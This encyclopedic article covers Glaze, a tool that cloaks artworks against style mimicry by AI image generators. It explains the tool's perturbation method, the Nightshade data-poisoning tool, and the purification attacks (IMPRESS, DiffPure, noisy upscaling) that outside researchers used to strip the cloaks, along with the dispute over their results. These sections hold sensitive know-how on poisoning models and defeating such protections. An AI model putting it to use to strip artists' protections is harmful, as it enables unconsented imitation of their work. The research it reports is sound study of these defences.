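# Glaze: a tool against the imitation of artists' styles by AI, and the dispute over whether it works

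## Style mimicry, and how Glaze came to be made and used

Glaze is a free program that makes small changes to an artwork's image file so that an AI image generator trained on it learns the wrong style. The SAND Lab, a computer security group at the University of Chicago, released it in March 2023 for artists who want to show their work online without helping other people imitate it. Artists have since downloaded it millions of times. In 2024, another group of researchers reported that simple methods remove the protection, and the two groups disagree about what artists should conclude from that.

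Glaze is meant to stop style mimicry, the use of an image generator to make new pictures in a particular artist's style without the artist's consent. A person or company that attempts this is called a mimic.

### How an image generator learns a style

Text-to-image models, such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, turn written prompts into pictures. Developers train them on huge numbers of captioned pictures, most of which they scrape, or collect automatically, from the web. LAION, which supplied training data for Stable Diffusion, holds some 5 billion images from 3 billion web pages, and its compilers did not filter out copyrighted work.

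*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the program, outlines how a text-to-image model is trained. A component called the feature extractor, Φ, converts each picture x into a list of numbers, Φ(x), called its features. These hold, in compressed form, what the picture shows, where things sit in it, its colours and its style. A second component, the generator G, takes the picture's caption s and predicts another list of numbers, G(s). Training adjusts G over millions of pairs of pictures and captions until G(s) comes close to Φ(x). When a user later types a prompt, G produces features to fit it, and a decoder turns those features into a picture.

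The generator therefore learns from the features, not from the picture as a person sees it. Inside such a model, a style amounts to a region of this space of numbers that the captions have linked to certain words. "A painting in the style of Greg Rutkowski" works as a prompt because the training data includes many pictures by Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy artist, labeled with his name. Ben Zhao, who leads the SAND Lab with Heather Zheng, says people use Rutkowski's name on Midjourney up to 150,000 times a month, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*. The same prompt fails for an artist with less work online because the model has seen too few examples labeled with that artist's name.

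Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, gets around this. The mimic downloads an open model, usually Stable Diffusion, and collects pictures by one artist. Each picture needs a caption, which software can write, and the mimic adds the artist's name to each caption. Training then resumes on these pairs alone. This ties the name to whatever features the pictures share, so a prompt containing the name will produce subjects the artist never painted, in something close to the artist's style. Shan and colleagues reported that as few as 20 pictures are enough, and measured an average time of 18.3 minutes on a GTX 1080, a cheap consumer graphics card. The mimic pays nothing for Stable Diffusion's original training, which by their figures took the equivalent of more than 277 months on a single high-end processor and cost about $600,000.

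In the first well-known case of style mimicry, a Reddit user fine-tuned a model on the style of Hollie Mengert, an American artist, and posted it on Reddit for anyone to use. Sarah Andersen, a cartoonist, later reported that image generators could imitate her drawings too. Businesses followed, including Scenario.gg, a web service that made a model of a style from pictures a customer uploaded, and CivitAI, which built a large marketplace where people share fine-tuned models.

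Style mimicry is an awkward problem for artists because they need to post pictures to attract buyers, and a mimic needs those same pictures. In their conference talk, Shan and colleagues gave the example of the painter Kelly McKernan, who lives on commissions and print sales and finds customers by posting sample work online. More than 50 of McKernan's paintings had ended up in LAION's collection.

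### From faces to paintings

The SAND Lab worked on facial recognition before it turned to style mimicry. In 2020 it released Fawkes, a program that alters personal photographs so that a recognition system trained on them fails to learn the person's face. Fawkes uses an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input that is computed to make a model misread it. This is possible because a feature extractor weighs the details of a picture differently from the human eye, so an alteration that a person would hardly notice can change the extracted features a great deal. The University of Chicago reported that Fawkes had been downloaded nearly one million times by early 2023.

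Kim Van Deun, a Belgian illustrator of fantasy creatures, had come across Fawkes and had wanted to shield photographs of herself. She wrote to the lab to ask whether Fawkes could also protect her art. Zhao told University of Chicago Magazine that the reaction was "Why does art need protection?" Fawkes could not protect it, but Van Deun told the researchers about an upcoming online town hall run by the Concept Art Association, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025). (Concept artists draw the first designs for characters and settings in films and games.) The sources disagree on when this began. Shan and colleagues date the first approach from artists to September 2022, while Chicago magazine says the town hall was added to Zhao's calendar in June. The town hall took place in November.

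Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who had worked on Marvel's *Doctor Strange*, hosted it. Rutkowski described searching for his own name and finding imitations. Zhao was first in line to ask questions and offered several ideas, including a way to trace how much of an artist's work had gone into a model, so that the artist could claim a share of the profits. Ortiz wanted a more direct tool, one that would make a prompt with her name in it produce pictures of bananas.

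Ortiz gave the team her entire catalogue for testing, and her painting *Musa Victoriosa* became the first work that an artist released publicly under Glaze's protection. In January 2023, she and two other artists filed a class-action lawsuit against Stability AI, Midjourney and others. The Concept Art Association had raised more than $200,000 to oppose AI art. Through Ortiz, the association and other artists, the researchers learned how much visible alteration professionals would accept in a finished picture, and reached more than a thousand survey respondents.

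They could not simply reuse Fawkes. A face-recognition model only has to tell people apart, so its features mostly concern identity, and a modest perturbation is enough to make it misidentify a face. An image generator has to rebuild whole pictures, so its features also cover objects, positions and colours. Shan and colleagues found that Fawkes spread its changes across all of these instead of concentrating them on style, and that it performed poorly against style mimicry even when the changes were highly visible. Glaze instead computes a perturbation aimed at style, which its makers call a style cloak. Work on Glaze began in December 2022 and took about three months.

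### What artists expected from AI

The researchers ran a survey in January 2023, while they were building Glaze. A few professional artists shared it with their community groups, and it reached members of the Concept Art Association and the Animation Guild, a union. Of the 1,207 respondents, 46% were full-time artists, 50% were part-time or freelance artists, and 4% were not artists but felt they had a stake in the matter. Among the artists, 62% reported five years' experience or less.

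Of the artists surveyed, 97% thought that AI mimicry would reduce some artists' job security, and 88% thought it would discourage students from taking up art. Asked about their own job security, 78% expected an effect, with 24% saying it had already happened and another 53% expecting it within three years. When the researchers showed respondents original pictures by 23 artists next to a model's imitations, 77% judged the imitations successful or very successful, and fewer than 5% judged them failures. Several respondents said that they could find differences if they looked closely, but doubted that the public would.

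More than 95% of the artists posted their work online. Of those, 53% expected to reduce or remove it, if they had not already done so, and 55% of that group believed a smaller online presence would significantly affect their careers. Taking all their work down would protect artists from new mimics but also hide it from customers. Glaze was meant to let them keep their work online without its style being mimicked.

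These percentages are probably too high for artists at large. The survey circulated through networks that were already organising against AI art, and many respondents refused the payment that the researchers offered, which hints at how strongly they felt. Artists who had no opinion about image generators, or who had begun to use them, had less reason to respond. Still, it would take a very lopsided sample to turn a minority worry into 97%. The percentages are also mostly forecasts. The 24% who reported an effect on their job security come closest to evidence of actual damage, but even that is the artists' own judgement, without records of lost commissions to support it.

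In their free-text answers, most participants objected to the scraping of their work without permission or payment, and not only to the existence of AI art. One wrote that there would be "no problem" if companies asked artists first and paid them. Glaze can only make unlicensed training less rewarding and cannot get artists paid.

### Release, versions and use

The lab released Glaze for Windows and Mac in March 2023 and warned that future attacks might defeat it. The announcement on Twitter drew 4.8 million views. Someone anonymously added the program to a user-reported list of viruses, so computers flagged the download as malware. Zhao blamed "tech bros", but according to Chicago magazine, nobody knows who did it.

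Hardware was another obstacle. Computing a style cloak for one picture took an average of 1.2 minutes on a fast graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor. Many artists worked on tablets, phones or old machines, though the team had assumed they owned desktop computers capable of running Glaze. In August 2023 the lab therefore opened WebGlaze, a free web service. The artist uploads a picture and chooses a strength, and a server computes the cloak and emails back the result. According to the Glaze Project's website, the service first ran on Amazon's cloud and now uses a machine in the basement of the lab's building. It is open by invitation only, to artists who do not use generative AI.

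WebGlaze also exposed a fault in how the team judged its cloaks. Version 1.0 automatically checked whether each picture's cloak was strong enough, using a score based on CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Further tests showed that the score measured whether the false style had appeared in a mimic's output, but not how much of the artist's real style remained. Sometimes the real style was still visible. Version 1.1 dropped the score and set the cloak's strength according to the kind of art.

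The desktop program went through similar repairs. Version 1.1.1 fixed a bug in version 1.1 that left too many visible marks on pictures, and Softpedia's *Glaze Changelog* (2024) dates the fix to 10 February 2024. The changelog gives the same version number for 15 April, but the improvements listed there, chiefly for cartoons and other art with smooth surfaces, match the lab's description of Glaze 2.0. The lab released version 2.1 in response to the attack that outside researchers made public that June. The newest version on the Glaze Project's website is 2.2, for Windows, which supports newer Nvidia graphics cards.

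In early 2024 the lab also released Nightshade, which people often mention with Glaze. While Glaze protects one artist's style against fine-tuning, Nightshade is meant to damage the models themselves by corrupting what they learn about objects. A picture of a cat altered by Nightshade still looks like a cat to a person, but a model that trains on enough such pictures will start to produce, say, chairs when a user asks for cats. A few hundred pictures can be enough, according to Scientific American. Zhao hopes the cost of cleaning up scraped data will push companies towards buying licences. Some artists run their pictures through both programs, Nightshade first.

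Glaze and Nightshade have separate download counts, but a figure for "the lab's tools" can be mistaken for a figure for Glaze alone. Glaze had more than 740,000 downloads by June 2023 and 1 million by July. MIT Technology Review's *Shawn Shan* (2024), a profile of the doctoral student who wrote the algorithm, gave nearly 3.5 million for Glaze and over 700,000 for Nightshade. In March 2025, Chicago magazine reported more than 5 million for Glaze and more than 2 million for Nightshade. An undated University of Chicago Magazine article that looks back on Glaze's first 21 months puts its later count at almost seven million. That figure may include Nightshade, since it is close to the sum of the two March 2025 totals, although the article attributes all of it to Glaze.

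These figures count downloads, not users. An artist who installed each new version may well be counted several times, and one who uses only WebGlaze is not counted at all. A download also does not mean that the person went on to cloak any pictures.

In August 2023, Shan and colleagues won a Distinguished Paper Award at the USENIX Security Symposium, one of the main computer security conferences, and shared that year's Internet Defense Prize. Both awards came before the strongest outside tests of the program. The lab also won a Chicago Innovation Award in 2023 and a special mention among *TIME*'s inventions of that year. MIT Technology Review named Shan its Innovator of the Year for 2024, and in October 2024 the Concept Art Association gave the team its Community Impact Award. The Glaze Project said this last award meant the most to it.

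Glaze is still free, and research grants have paid for it. The lab keeps the source code private to make it harder to design adaptive attacks, which are built with knowledge of the defence they are meant to beat. In December 2025 the team announced a nonprofit organisation, ETCH. The team also continues to hand out WebGlaze invitations at artists' conventions, including about 500 at one event in October 2025.

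## How Glaze computes a style cloak, and what its authors' tests found

### Why cloaks made for faces failed on paintings

Stable Diffusion's feature extractor is one half of an autoencoder, a model that compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. Autoencoders are hard to mislead. In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) altered small pictures of digits to try to make an autoencoder rebuild a completely different target picture. Changes large enough to fool a classifier, a model that only assigns labels, barely affected the rebuilt pictures. Bringing the output closer to the target required a roughly proportional increase in the distortion of the input. A classifier's internal scores also changed in proportion to the distortion, but a classifier then converts its scores into probabilities, and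 at that step a small change can switch the label.

A cloak for artworks therefore has less effect for the same amount of visible change, and the choice of which features to change matters a great deal. Shan and colleagues showed this by adapting three earlier tools to artworks, using the same feature extractor and limit on visible change for each. The adapted Fawkes pushed a picture's features towards those of a randomly chosen work by another artist. LowKey, also made for faces, pushed the features away from the original in any direction. PhotoGuard, a tool against AI editing of photographs, shrank all the features towards zero. Fawkes did best, but only 41.0% of the artists who judged it rated the protection successful.

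Fawkes spread its changes too widely because its target, another artist's painting, differs from the original in subject and layout as well as style. An artist loses little if a model learns to draw the same mountains in someone else's style.

### The three steps

Shan and colleagues saw no way to define mathematically the features that carry style. Impressionism probably shows up mostly in colour features and cubism in shapes, and one style can look different from picture to picture. Because Glaze can't pick out the style features directly and change only those, it makes a second picture that ideally differs from the original only in style.

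Glaze begins by choosing a target style, T. For the 2023 tests, the researchers collected 1,119 candidates by searching WikiArt, a public collection of paintings, for combinations of artist and genre. Glaze runs a few pictures in each candidate style through the feature extractor and averages the results to get a central point for that style in the feature space. It computes the same kind of point for the artist's own work and ranks the candidates by their distance from it. It then picks one at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentiles, about 280 of the 1,119.

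A target style much closer to the artist's own might be useless. Untrained viewers often cannot tell Fauvism from Impressionism, for example, so an imitation that shifted from one to the other could still pass as the artist's work. Protection is strongest if the artist keeps the same target for every picture. Ben Zhao told TechCrunch in March 2023 that the team looks for publicly known styles so that the cloaks do not infringe on another artist's style.

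The second step is style transfer, which redraws the artwork x in another style, T, while keeping its subject and layout. Stable Diffusion can do this when given x and a prompt such as "oil painting by Van Gogh". The resulting picture, Ω(x,T), serves only as a target for the last step.

Finally, Glaze searches for the style cloak δ, a set of small changes to the artwork's pixels, that minimises

‖Φ(Ω(x,T)) − Φ(x+δ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS − p, 0)

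Here x+δ is the cloaked picture that the artist will post, and Φ is the feature extractor. The expression between double bars compares the redrawn picture's list of features with the cloaked picture's by subtracting them entry by entry, squaring each difference and adding up the squares. The total is small when the extractor produces nearly the same features for both pictures.

The second term keeps the cloak from becoming too visible. LPIPS estimates how different x and x+δ look to a person, and p is the perturbation budget, the largest difference the artist will accept. The max sets the penalty to zero when LPIPS is at or below p. Above p, the penalty is the excess multiplied by α, a positive weight.

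LPIPS stands for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). They collected 484,000 judgements from people who saw a patch of a picture and two distorted copies, and chose the copy that looked closer to the original. Comparing pixel values predicts such choices badly. Blurring, for example, changes a picture a lot to the eye but changes its pixels only a little. Distances between the internal features of a neural network predicted the choices much better, and the researchers improved the fit by weighting those features to match the judgements. However, people spent only about three seconds on each judgement, and the patches were 64 by 64 pixels. An artist looking over a finished painting may be stricter, so LPIPS alone is not enough to determine what value of p is acceptable.

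An example with invented numbers shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose p is 0.05 and the program compares two cloaks for the same painting. Cloak A leaves a squared feature distance of 9 and has an LPIPS of 0.04. Cloak B comes closer to the target, with a squared distance of 4, but its LPIPS of 0.09 is 0.04 over budget.

| | Feature term | Penalty at α = 200 | Total at α = 200 | Penalty at α = 50 | Total at α = 50 |
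|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloak A | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Cloak B | 4 | 200 × 0.04 = 8 | 12 | 50 × 0.04 = 2 | 6 |

The program keeps the cloak with the lower total, which is A when α is 200 and B when α is 50. The two tie at α = 125. In this form p is a soft limit, and if α is too low, the program will accept a cloak well over budget in exchange for a better match. Staying far below p doesn't reduce the penalty, which is zero at both 0.01 and 0.05, so the search tends to use the whole budget.

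In the 2023 tests, Glaze adjusted each picture's cloak 500 times. When prompted with the artist's name, a generator fine-tuned on the cloaked pictures produces images closer to the target style. Captions do not interfere with this effect, since captioning software still described the cloaked pictures correctly. The cloaks had probably left the pictures' subjects mostly unchanged.

### How the researchers tested it

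Shan and colleagues tested Glaze by trying to imitate artists' styles themselves. Four professional artists lent them between 26 and 34 unpublished pieces each, and an automated comparison found none of these in the public training sets. The researchers also used 30 pictures from WikiArt by each of 195 historical artists, including Monet and Van Gogh. They included these artists as a harder test of Glaze's protection, because the models had already trained on some of their paintings.

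For each artist, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, the newest version at the time, on 80% of the pictures. They then prompted it with captions of the remaining 20% to compare each imitation with a real work on the same subject.

In the main survey, 1,156 artists judged the results, and 151 of them took part in a longer follow-up that covered the harder conditions and the countermeasures. For each attempt at imitation, a judge saw four real pictures by an artist and four imitations, then rated the protection on a five-point scale. The protection success rate is the share of judges who answered "successful" or "very successful". At least ten people rated each attempt, and the attempts covered 13 of the artists being imitated, the four current ones and nine historical ones.

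The researchers also used an automatic measure, the CLIP-based genre shift, for all 199 artists. CLIP, which matches images to text, ranks 40 genres by how well they fit an imitation. The imitation counts as shifted if the artist's real genre is not in the top three. The test is coarse because an imitation can stay in the right genre and look nothing like the artist's work, and because CLIP cannot distinguish a good picture from a ruined one.

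### What they found in 2023

The protection success rate was 4.6% without a cloak, meaning that almost every judge thought the imitation had worked, and 93.3% with cloaks at p = 0.05. The genre shift rose from 2.4% to 96.0%. Protection was slightly higher for current artists (94.3%) than for historical ones (93.3%).

The judges belonged to a community that wanted Glaze to work, and the survey asked them to rate its success. That could have inflated the scores, but it cannot explain the whole gap, since the success rate among the same kind of judges was only 4.6% for uncloaked work. A bigger problem is that a high success rate can mean either that the style has changed or that the picture is poor. When the researchers repeated the test on DALL·E-mega, a weaker image generator, about 30% of judges rated the protection successful even without a cloak, because the model drew badly. If the rate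 is high because the pictures are poor, the protection lasts only until somebody finds a way to improve them.

Larger budgets raised the rate slightly, to 95.9% at p = 0.1 and 96.1% at p = 0.2. To learn how much visible change artists would accept, the researchers showed each of the 1,156 artists three pairs of original and cloaked pictures and asked whether they would post the cloaked one on their own website. At p = 0.03, 94.3% were willing, as were more than 92% at p = 0.05 and 32.8% at p = 0.2, where anyone can see the changes. Over 80% said they already put watermarks on their pictures or posted them at low resolution, which may be why they were so tolerant.

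Shawn Shan said in UChicago CS's *UChicago Scientists Develop New Tool to Protect Artists from AI Mimicry* that "with Glaze, the more you perturb the image, the better the protection." But by the paper's figures, raising the perturbation level from 0.05 to 0.2 improved protection by less than three percentage points and lost the approval of most artists. The researchers chose 0.05 for their experiments. Even mild cloaks were visible to some people, and TechCrunch's reporter noticed some fuzziness in the paper's sample pictures.

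So far the artist and the mimic had used the same feature extractor, which is the easiest case for Glaze. Shan (2025), in *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*, a dissertation that reprints the 2023 study, also gives rates for different extractors. The rate was 93.5% when the extractors matched, 91.3% when the artist's had a different design, and 90.2% when it had also been trained on different pictures, in this case celebrities' faces. Models that learn similar tasks tend to share weaknesses, so a cloak computed for one often works against another.

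The researchers also tested Glaze on the service scenario.gg, without knowing which model it used. They uploaded work by the 4 current artists and 19 historical ones. Cloaks raised the protection success rate from 6.2% to 92.5% for the current artists and from 7.2% to 92.1% for the historical ones.

Most artists had uncloaked work online before Glaze existed, so the researchers mixed cloaked and original pictures in the mimic's training set. The protection success rate was 91.5% with three quarters of the pictures cloaked, 90.1% with half, and 87.2% with a quarter. More than 40% of the artists with work online expected to post enough in a year to bring their cloaked share above 20%, which is close to the lowest share tested. These results assume that the mimic trains on all the pictures. A mimic who could pick out the cloaked ones would train only on the rest.

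### Countermeasures

Shan and colleagues tested whether a mimic could tell cloaked pictures from originals. They gave an outlier detector 20 pictures known to be originals and used it to flag cloaked ones among new pictures by the same artist. Fewer than 65% of the pictures it flagged were cloaked, and it missed nearly half of the cloaked ones.

In their other tests, the mimic kept the cloaked pictures and tried to weaken the cloaks, knowing both the algorithm and the feature extractor. The dissertation gives the full set of results:

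| What the mimic did | Setting | Protection success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added random noise to the training pictures | strength 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 92.9%, 91.2%, 91.6% |
| Added noise, then denoised the generated pictures | | 89.3% |
| Compressed the training pictures as JPEGs | level 20, 15, 10 | 93.4%, 92.3%, 87.4% |
| Compressed them, then upscaled the generated pictures | | 85.3% |
| Retrained the feature extractor to resist cloaks | 1,000, 3,000, 5,000, 10,000 steps | 92.2%, 89.3%, 91.3%, 95.3% |

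Adding noise to the cloaked pictures or compressing them weakened the cloaks, but it degraded the imitations at least as quickly, because a model trained on noisy pictures learns to make noisy pictures. The judges counted these degraded imitations as successful protection. Cleaning up the model's output helped the mimic somewhat but left flaws, especially in faces.

The researchers restored the pictures that came out of the fine-tuned model, after it had already learned from damaged examples. A mimic can instead add noise to the training pictures and repair them before fine-tuning, so the 85.3% figure is weak evidence of how well Glaze resists that approach. The Glaze Project confirmed in 2024 that an attack of this kind had a significant effect on Glaze's first version.

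The last row of the table shows the results for a method that had already beaten Fawkes and LowKey. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) trained a recognition model on cloaked faces labelled with the correct names, and it learned to recognise people despite their cloaks. For Glaze, Shan and colleagues made many pairs of cloaked and original artworks and trained the feature extractor to produce the same features for both. They then had to retrain the rest of the image generator to work with the new features. The protection success rate fell at first, as the cloaks became less effective, and then rose as the generated pictures got worse. A variant that did not retrain the generator also failed.

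An image generator gives a different picture each time it runs, so a mimic can also keep generating until one happens to match the artist's style. The researchers generated 100 pictures per prompt and used CLIP to look for any in the artist's genre. They found at least one in 4.3% of cases, and more than 94.1% of judges still rated the protection successful for those pictures.

Within three months of release, people outside the lab had made their own attempts to defeat Glaze. One used PEZ, a method that takes a single picture and finds a prompt that will reproduce its style. Another smoothed the cloaked pictures repeatedly before training. Shan and colleagues reported that Glaze still worked against both, but they supported this with sample pictures and gave no ratings by artists.

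### Why a small shift might be enough

Robust training defeated face cloaks but not Glaze, which the researchers attribute to the different kinds of output in the two tasks. A face recogniser must choose one name from a list, so if training removes most of a cloak's effect, the model may be a little less confident but still picks the right name. An image generator's output varies continuously, so any shift that remains in the features appears in the picture as a blend of the artist's style and the target style.

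They add that an imitation is useful only if it is good, and that even a slight blend of styles can look wrong, as when Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes appear in a realistic portrait. Zhao similarly told TechCrunch that Glaze never moves a style all the way to its target and produces "some sort of hybrid".

The first half of this argument is sound and fits what Tabacof and colleagues found about proportional effects. The second half is less certain. If the output changes continuously, a countermeasure that removes most of a cloak leaves only a small flaw, and whether that flaw ruins an imitation depends on the viewer. Several artists in the lab's survey doubted that the public would notice the flaws in ordinary imitations, and a mimic who wants cheap pictures for that public can accept a few more.

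### The limits they conceded

The 2023 paper names two main limitations. One is that Glaze works only if a share of the mimic's training pictures are cloaked. That may never happen for established artists, because their styles have settled and other people downloaded much of their work before Glaze existed. These artists have to rely on websites and companies to honour requests to remove that work. Younger artists are better placed. More than 81% of those surveyed said their style had changed over their career, and half of these worried less about the theft of their old styles.

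The other limitation is that artists cannot update the cloak on copies of a picture that people have already saved. They can post a new version, but a method of defeating the old cloak, even one invented years later, will work on the saved copies. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made this objection to face cloaks in 2021. Shan and colleagues accepted that it also applied to Glaze, writing that they were "under no illusion" that the tool would remain future-proof.

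Some kinds of art are also harder to cloak. Zhao gave TechCrunch the example of an architectural sketch, where clean black lines on white paper leave few places to hide a change. A textured oil painting can take a much stronger cloak before anyone notices.

The Glaze website warns that the program is "less or not effective" for styles that newer base models, such as SDXL and SD3, have already learned. It gives impressionism and Van Gogh as examples. This appears to conflict with the 2023 tests, in which Glaze scored 93.3% for historical artists of this kind. But those tests used an older model and measured whether cloaked pictures spoiled fine-tuning. A mimic doesn't need fine-tuning to imitate Van Gogh with a model that has already learned his style.

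Zhao hoped to make removing the cloak from each picture so expensive that most mimics would give up, but he did not claim that Glaze would be impossible to beat. He told TechCrunch that in earlier research, countermeasures had taken a year or sometimes more to appear.

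## How other researchers tested Glaze and removed its protection

The first method designed to remove Glaze's cloaks appeared in 2023, the year Glaze was released. Like most later methods, it uses purification, which means processing a protected picture to remove the perturbation before training a model on it.

### Why purification can work

A style cloak has to leave the artwork looking almost unchanged, so the picture still contains everything a person uses to recognise the style, and only the feature extractor misidentifies it. The cloak is a pattern computed for the exact pixels of one picture, and it weakens if enough of them change. A mimic can therefore defeat it without recovering the original, by making a plausible redrawing that keeps the visible style and breaks up the pattern.

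Image generators are good at removing Glaze's cloak from a picture. Stable Diffusion, for example, is a diffusion model, which learns to make pictures by removing random noise from them. If a mimic adds noise to a cloaked picture, the noise covers part of the cloak, and a diffusion model can then fill in the damaged spots with pixels it predicts belong there. In a 2024 note on one such method, the Glaze team compared it to firing many small pellets at a picture and painting over the holes. The new pixels replace some of the artist's own work along with the cloak, and how much of the style is lost as a result is one of the points in dispute.

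### IMPRESS and the Glaze team's reply

*IMPRESS* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2023) exploits a side effect of cloaks. When Stable Diffusion's autoencoder compresses and rebuilds an ordinary picture, the result looks much like the original, but a cloaked picture comes back visibly changed because the model has encoded it incorrectly. IMPRESS searches for a picture that looks like the cloaked one but changes little when the autoencoder compresses and rebuilds it.

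The researchers measured success by how often CLIP ranked the artist's real genre among the top three for an imitation. The rate was 90.8% for imitations of unprotected work, 42.5% for imitations of cloaked work, and 87.0% after IMPRESS purified the cloaked pictures. Compressing or resizing the cloaked pictures instead raised the rate to about 65%.

The 42.5% is surprisingly high, because Shan and colleagues had found by nearly the same measure that only about 4% of imitations of cloaked work stayed in the artist's genre. Cao and colleagues had rebuilt Glaze from the published description, and their copy was apparently much weaker than the real program, so IMPRESS had less protection to remove.

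They also tried to harden Glaze against their own method by making cloaks that would pass the round-trip test, but IMPRESS still raised the rate from 40.8% to 81.9%. Cloaking a picture and passing the test probably conflict, because a cloak works by making the model misread the picture, and a picture passes only if the model reads it correctly.

*A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) objected that the makers of IMPRESS had concentrated on famous dead painters such as Monet and Van Gogh. Stable Diffusion can already imitate those styles, so a mimic needs little from the purified pictures. The imitations had obvious flaws when the Glaze team ran the IMPRESS code on work by Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, and on work by Ivan Aivazovsky and Ivan Shishkin, two historical painters whose pictures have smooth surfaces. IMPRESS also blurred pictures that had not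 been cloaked.

They also objected to the automated scores. CLIP ignores image quality, so a method that removes the cloak but ruins the picture can still score well. The Glaze team had by then stopped using CLIP scores itself. Its reply to IMPRESS relied on sample pictures in the styles of four artists, without ratings. The samples show that IMPRESS can fail, but not how often it does.

### A test with human judges

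Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) met both objections in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* by using human judges and including living artists. They tested Glaze alongside two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Mist also misleads the feature extractor, while Anti-DreamBooth, designed to prevent fake pictures of people, disrupts the part of the generator that removes noise.

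The study covered five historical artists, including Albrecht Dürer and Edvard Munch, and five living ones from the portfolio site ArtStation. Two of the living artists had also taken part in the original Glaze tests. For each artist, the researchers protected 18 pictures with each tool and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the results. Glaze's code is private, so they used version 1.1.1 of the downloadable program at its strongest setting.

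The researchers protected every picture the mimic could use, which favours the artist, since most artists have some unprotected work online. Robust mimicry is style mimicry that succeeds even when all these pictures are protected. The study covered only mimics who fine-tune a model, not generators that copy a style from a reference picture supplied with the prompt.

The judges were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The researchers would have preferred artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that exposed weaknesses in the tools. The researchers screened out careless workers by adding control questions with clear answers and excluding anyone who got more than a fifth of them wrong.

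Each judge saw two pictures made from the same prompt, such as "an astronaut riding a horse". One came from a model trained on an artist's protected work and the other from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work. The judge chose which picture was of higher quality and, separately, which was closer to the artist's style.

The success rate is the share of judgements that favoured the picture made from protected work. Each artist had 10 prompts with 5 judges for each, giving 50 judgements on each question, so 21 in favour is a success rate of 42%. That means the judges chose these pictures slightly less often than the ones they were compared with, not that 42% of them were good. A rate of 50% means that the judges had no overall preference, so the protection achieved nothing. A rate near zero means that the protection spoiled almost every imitation.

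The results for Glaze, averaged over the ten artists, were as follows:

| What the mimic did | Quality | Style | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained directly on the cloaked pictures (the baseline) | 22.2% | 30.8% | 26.5% |
| Added random noise to them first | 29.6% | 35.4% | 32.5% |
| IMPRESS++: an extended IMPRESS that also cleans up the generated pictures | 35.4% | 27.8% | 31.6% |
| DiffPure: had a diffusion model partly redraw them first | 32.0% | 37.6% | 34.8% |
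| Noisy upscaling: added noise, then enlarged them with a model that fills in detail | 39.4% | 41.6% | 40.5% |
| Used the best of the four methods for each prompt | 56.6% | 51.2% | 53.9% |

IMPRESS++, the most complicated method, improved the quality of the imitations but made the style match slightly worse. Noisy upscaling worked best, and Hönig and colleagues reported a median success rate of 40% for it against Glaze. They said the output of their best methods was, on average, indistinguishable from mimicry of unprotected art. That claim is too strong for noisy upscaling alone. Its success rate was below 50% for eight of the ten artists, so the judges could evidently still see some difference.

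The figure in the last row is above 50%, but it compares the best of four attempts with a single attempt made from unprotected work. The judges' own votes decided which attempt was best, so chance also raises the figure. Even if all four methods were exactly as good as ordinary mimicry, the figure would be above 50% under this rule. However, a real mimic can also try several methods and keep the best picture.

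Living artists were no safer than historical ones. Across all three protection tools, noisy upscaling succeeded 42.2% of the time for historical artists and 43.5% for living ones, which counters the complaint that purification works only on styles the model already knows. For Glaze alone, the averages were 43% for historical artists and 38% for living ones, but one living artist accounts for most of that gap, and the other four average 42%.

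Results varied much more between individual artists. Against Glaze, noisy upscaling scored 21% for one living artist and 56% for another. The researchers found that it did worst where the model was already bad at imitating the artist's unprotected work. When all five judges had rejected the purified version, the researchers often found a clean picture with no trace of the cloak, in a style that neither model had captured. Some of the apparent protection in these figures therefore comes from Stable Diffusion 2.1's inability to learn certain styles from 18 pictures. Artists can't check in advance whether theirs is one of those styles.

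### Glaze without any attempt at removal

Hönig and colleagues also argued that Glaze performed far worse than its makers had reported, even when the mimic did nothing to remove it. They wrote that judges preferred the imitation of cloaked work 30% of the time when the mimic used an ordinary fine-tuning script. They compared this with a maximum of 10%, which they derived from the Glaze paper.

In that paper, imitations of uncloaked work failed in roughly 4% of judgements, and imitations of cloaked work succeeded in roughly 6%. A judge would prefer the imitation of cloaked work only if it succeeded or the imitation of uncloaked work failed, which can happen in at most about 10% of comparisons (6% + 4%).

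The arithmetic is right, but it wrongly assumes that both studies' judges had the same standards and saw equally good imitations. In a separate check, Hönig and colleagues asked online workers to rate the imitations made from unprotected work, and the workers considered a little over 70% of them successful. The failure rate could therefore be as high as 30% instead of 4%, which raises the ceiling to about 36%. Glaze's rate is below that, so the 30% figure alone doesn't contradict the 2023 results.

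Glaze can be compared more fairly with the other two tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, because the same judges compared all three with the same unprotected mimicry. When mimics made no attempt to remove the protection, their average success rate was 14.2% against Mist, 16.7% against Anti-DreamBooth and 26.5% against Glaze, so Glaze gave the weakest protection. This may be partly because its changes were gentler, since the researchers thought its pictures looked no more altered than the others, and sometimes less. After noisy upscaling, the rates were similar, at 43.5% for Mist, 44.5% for Anti-DreamBooth and 40.5% for Glaze.

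### Why the two papers disagree

Hönig and colleagues obtained the Glaze team's fine-tuning script and compared it with an ordinary one on cloaked pictures by Stas Voloshin, a living artist with a cartoon style. The cloaks worked against the Glaze team's script but were much less effective against the ordinary one. The Glaze team's script also produced worse imitations of Voloshin's unprotected work, and poor imitations are easier to spoil. This may be because the script used Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of version 2.1, which the Glaze paper names. Artists can't choose a mimic's software, so the result with the better script is more relevant to them.

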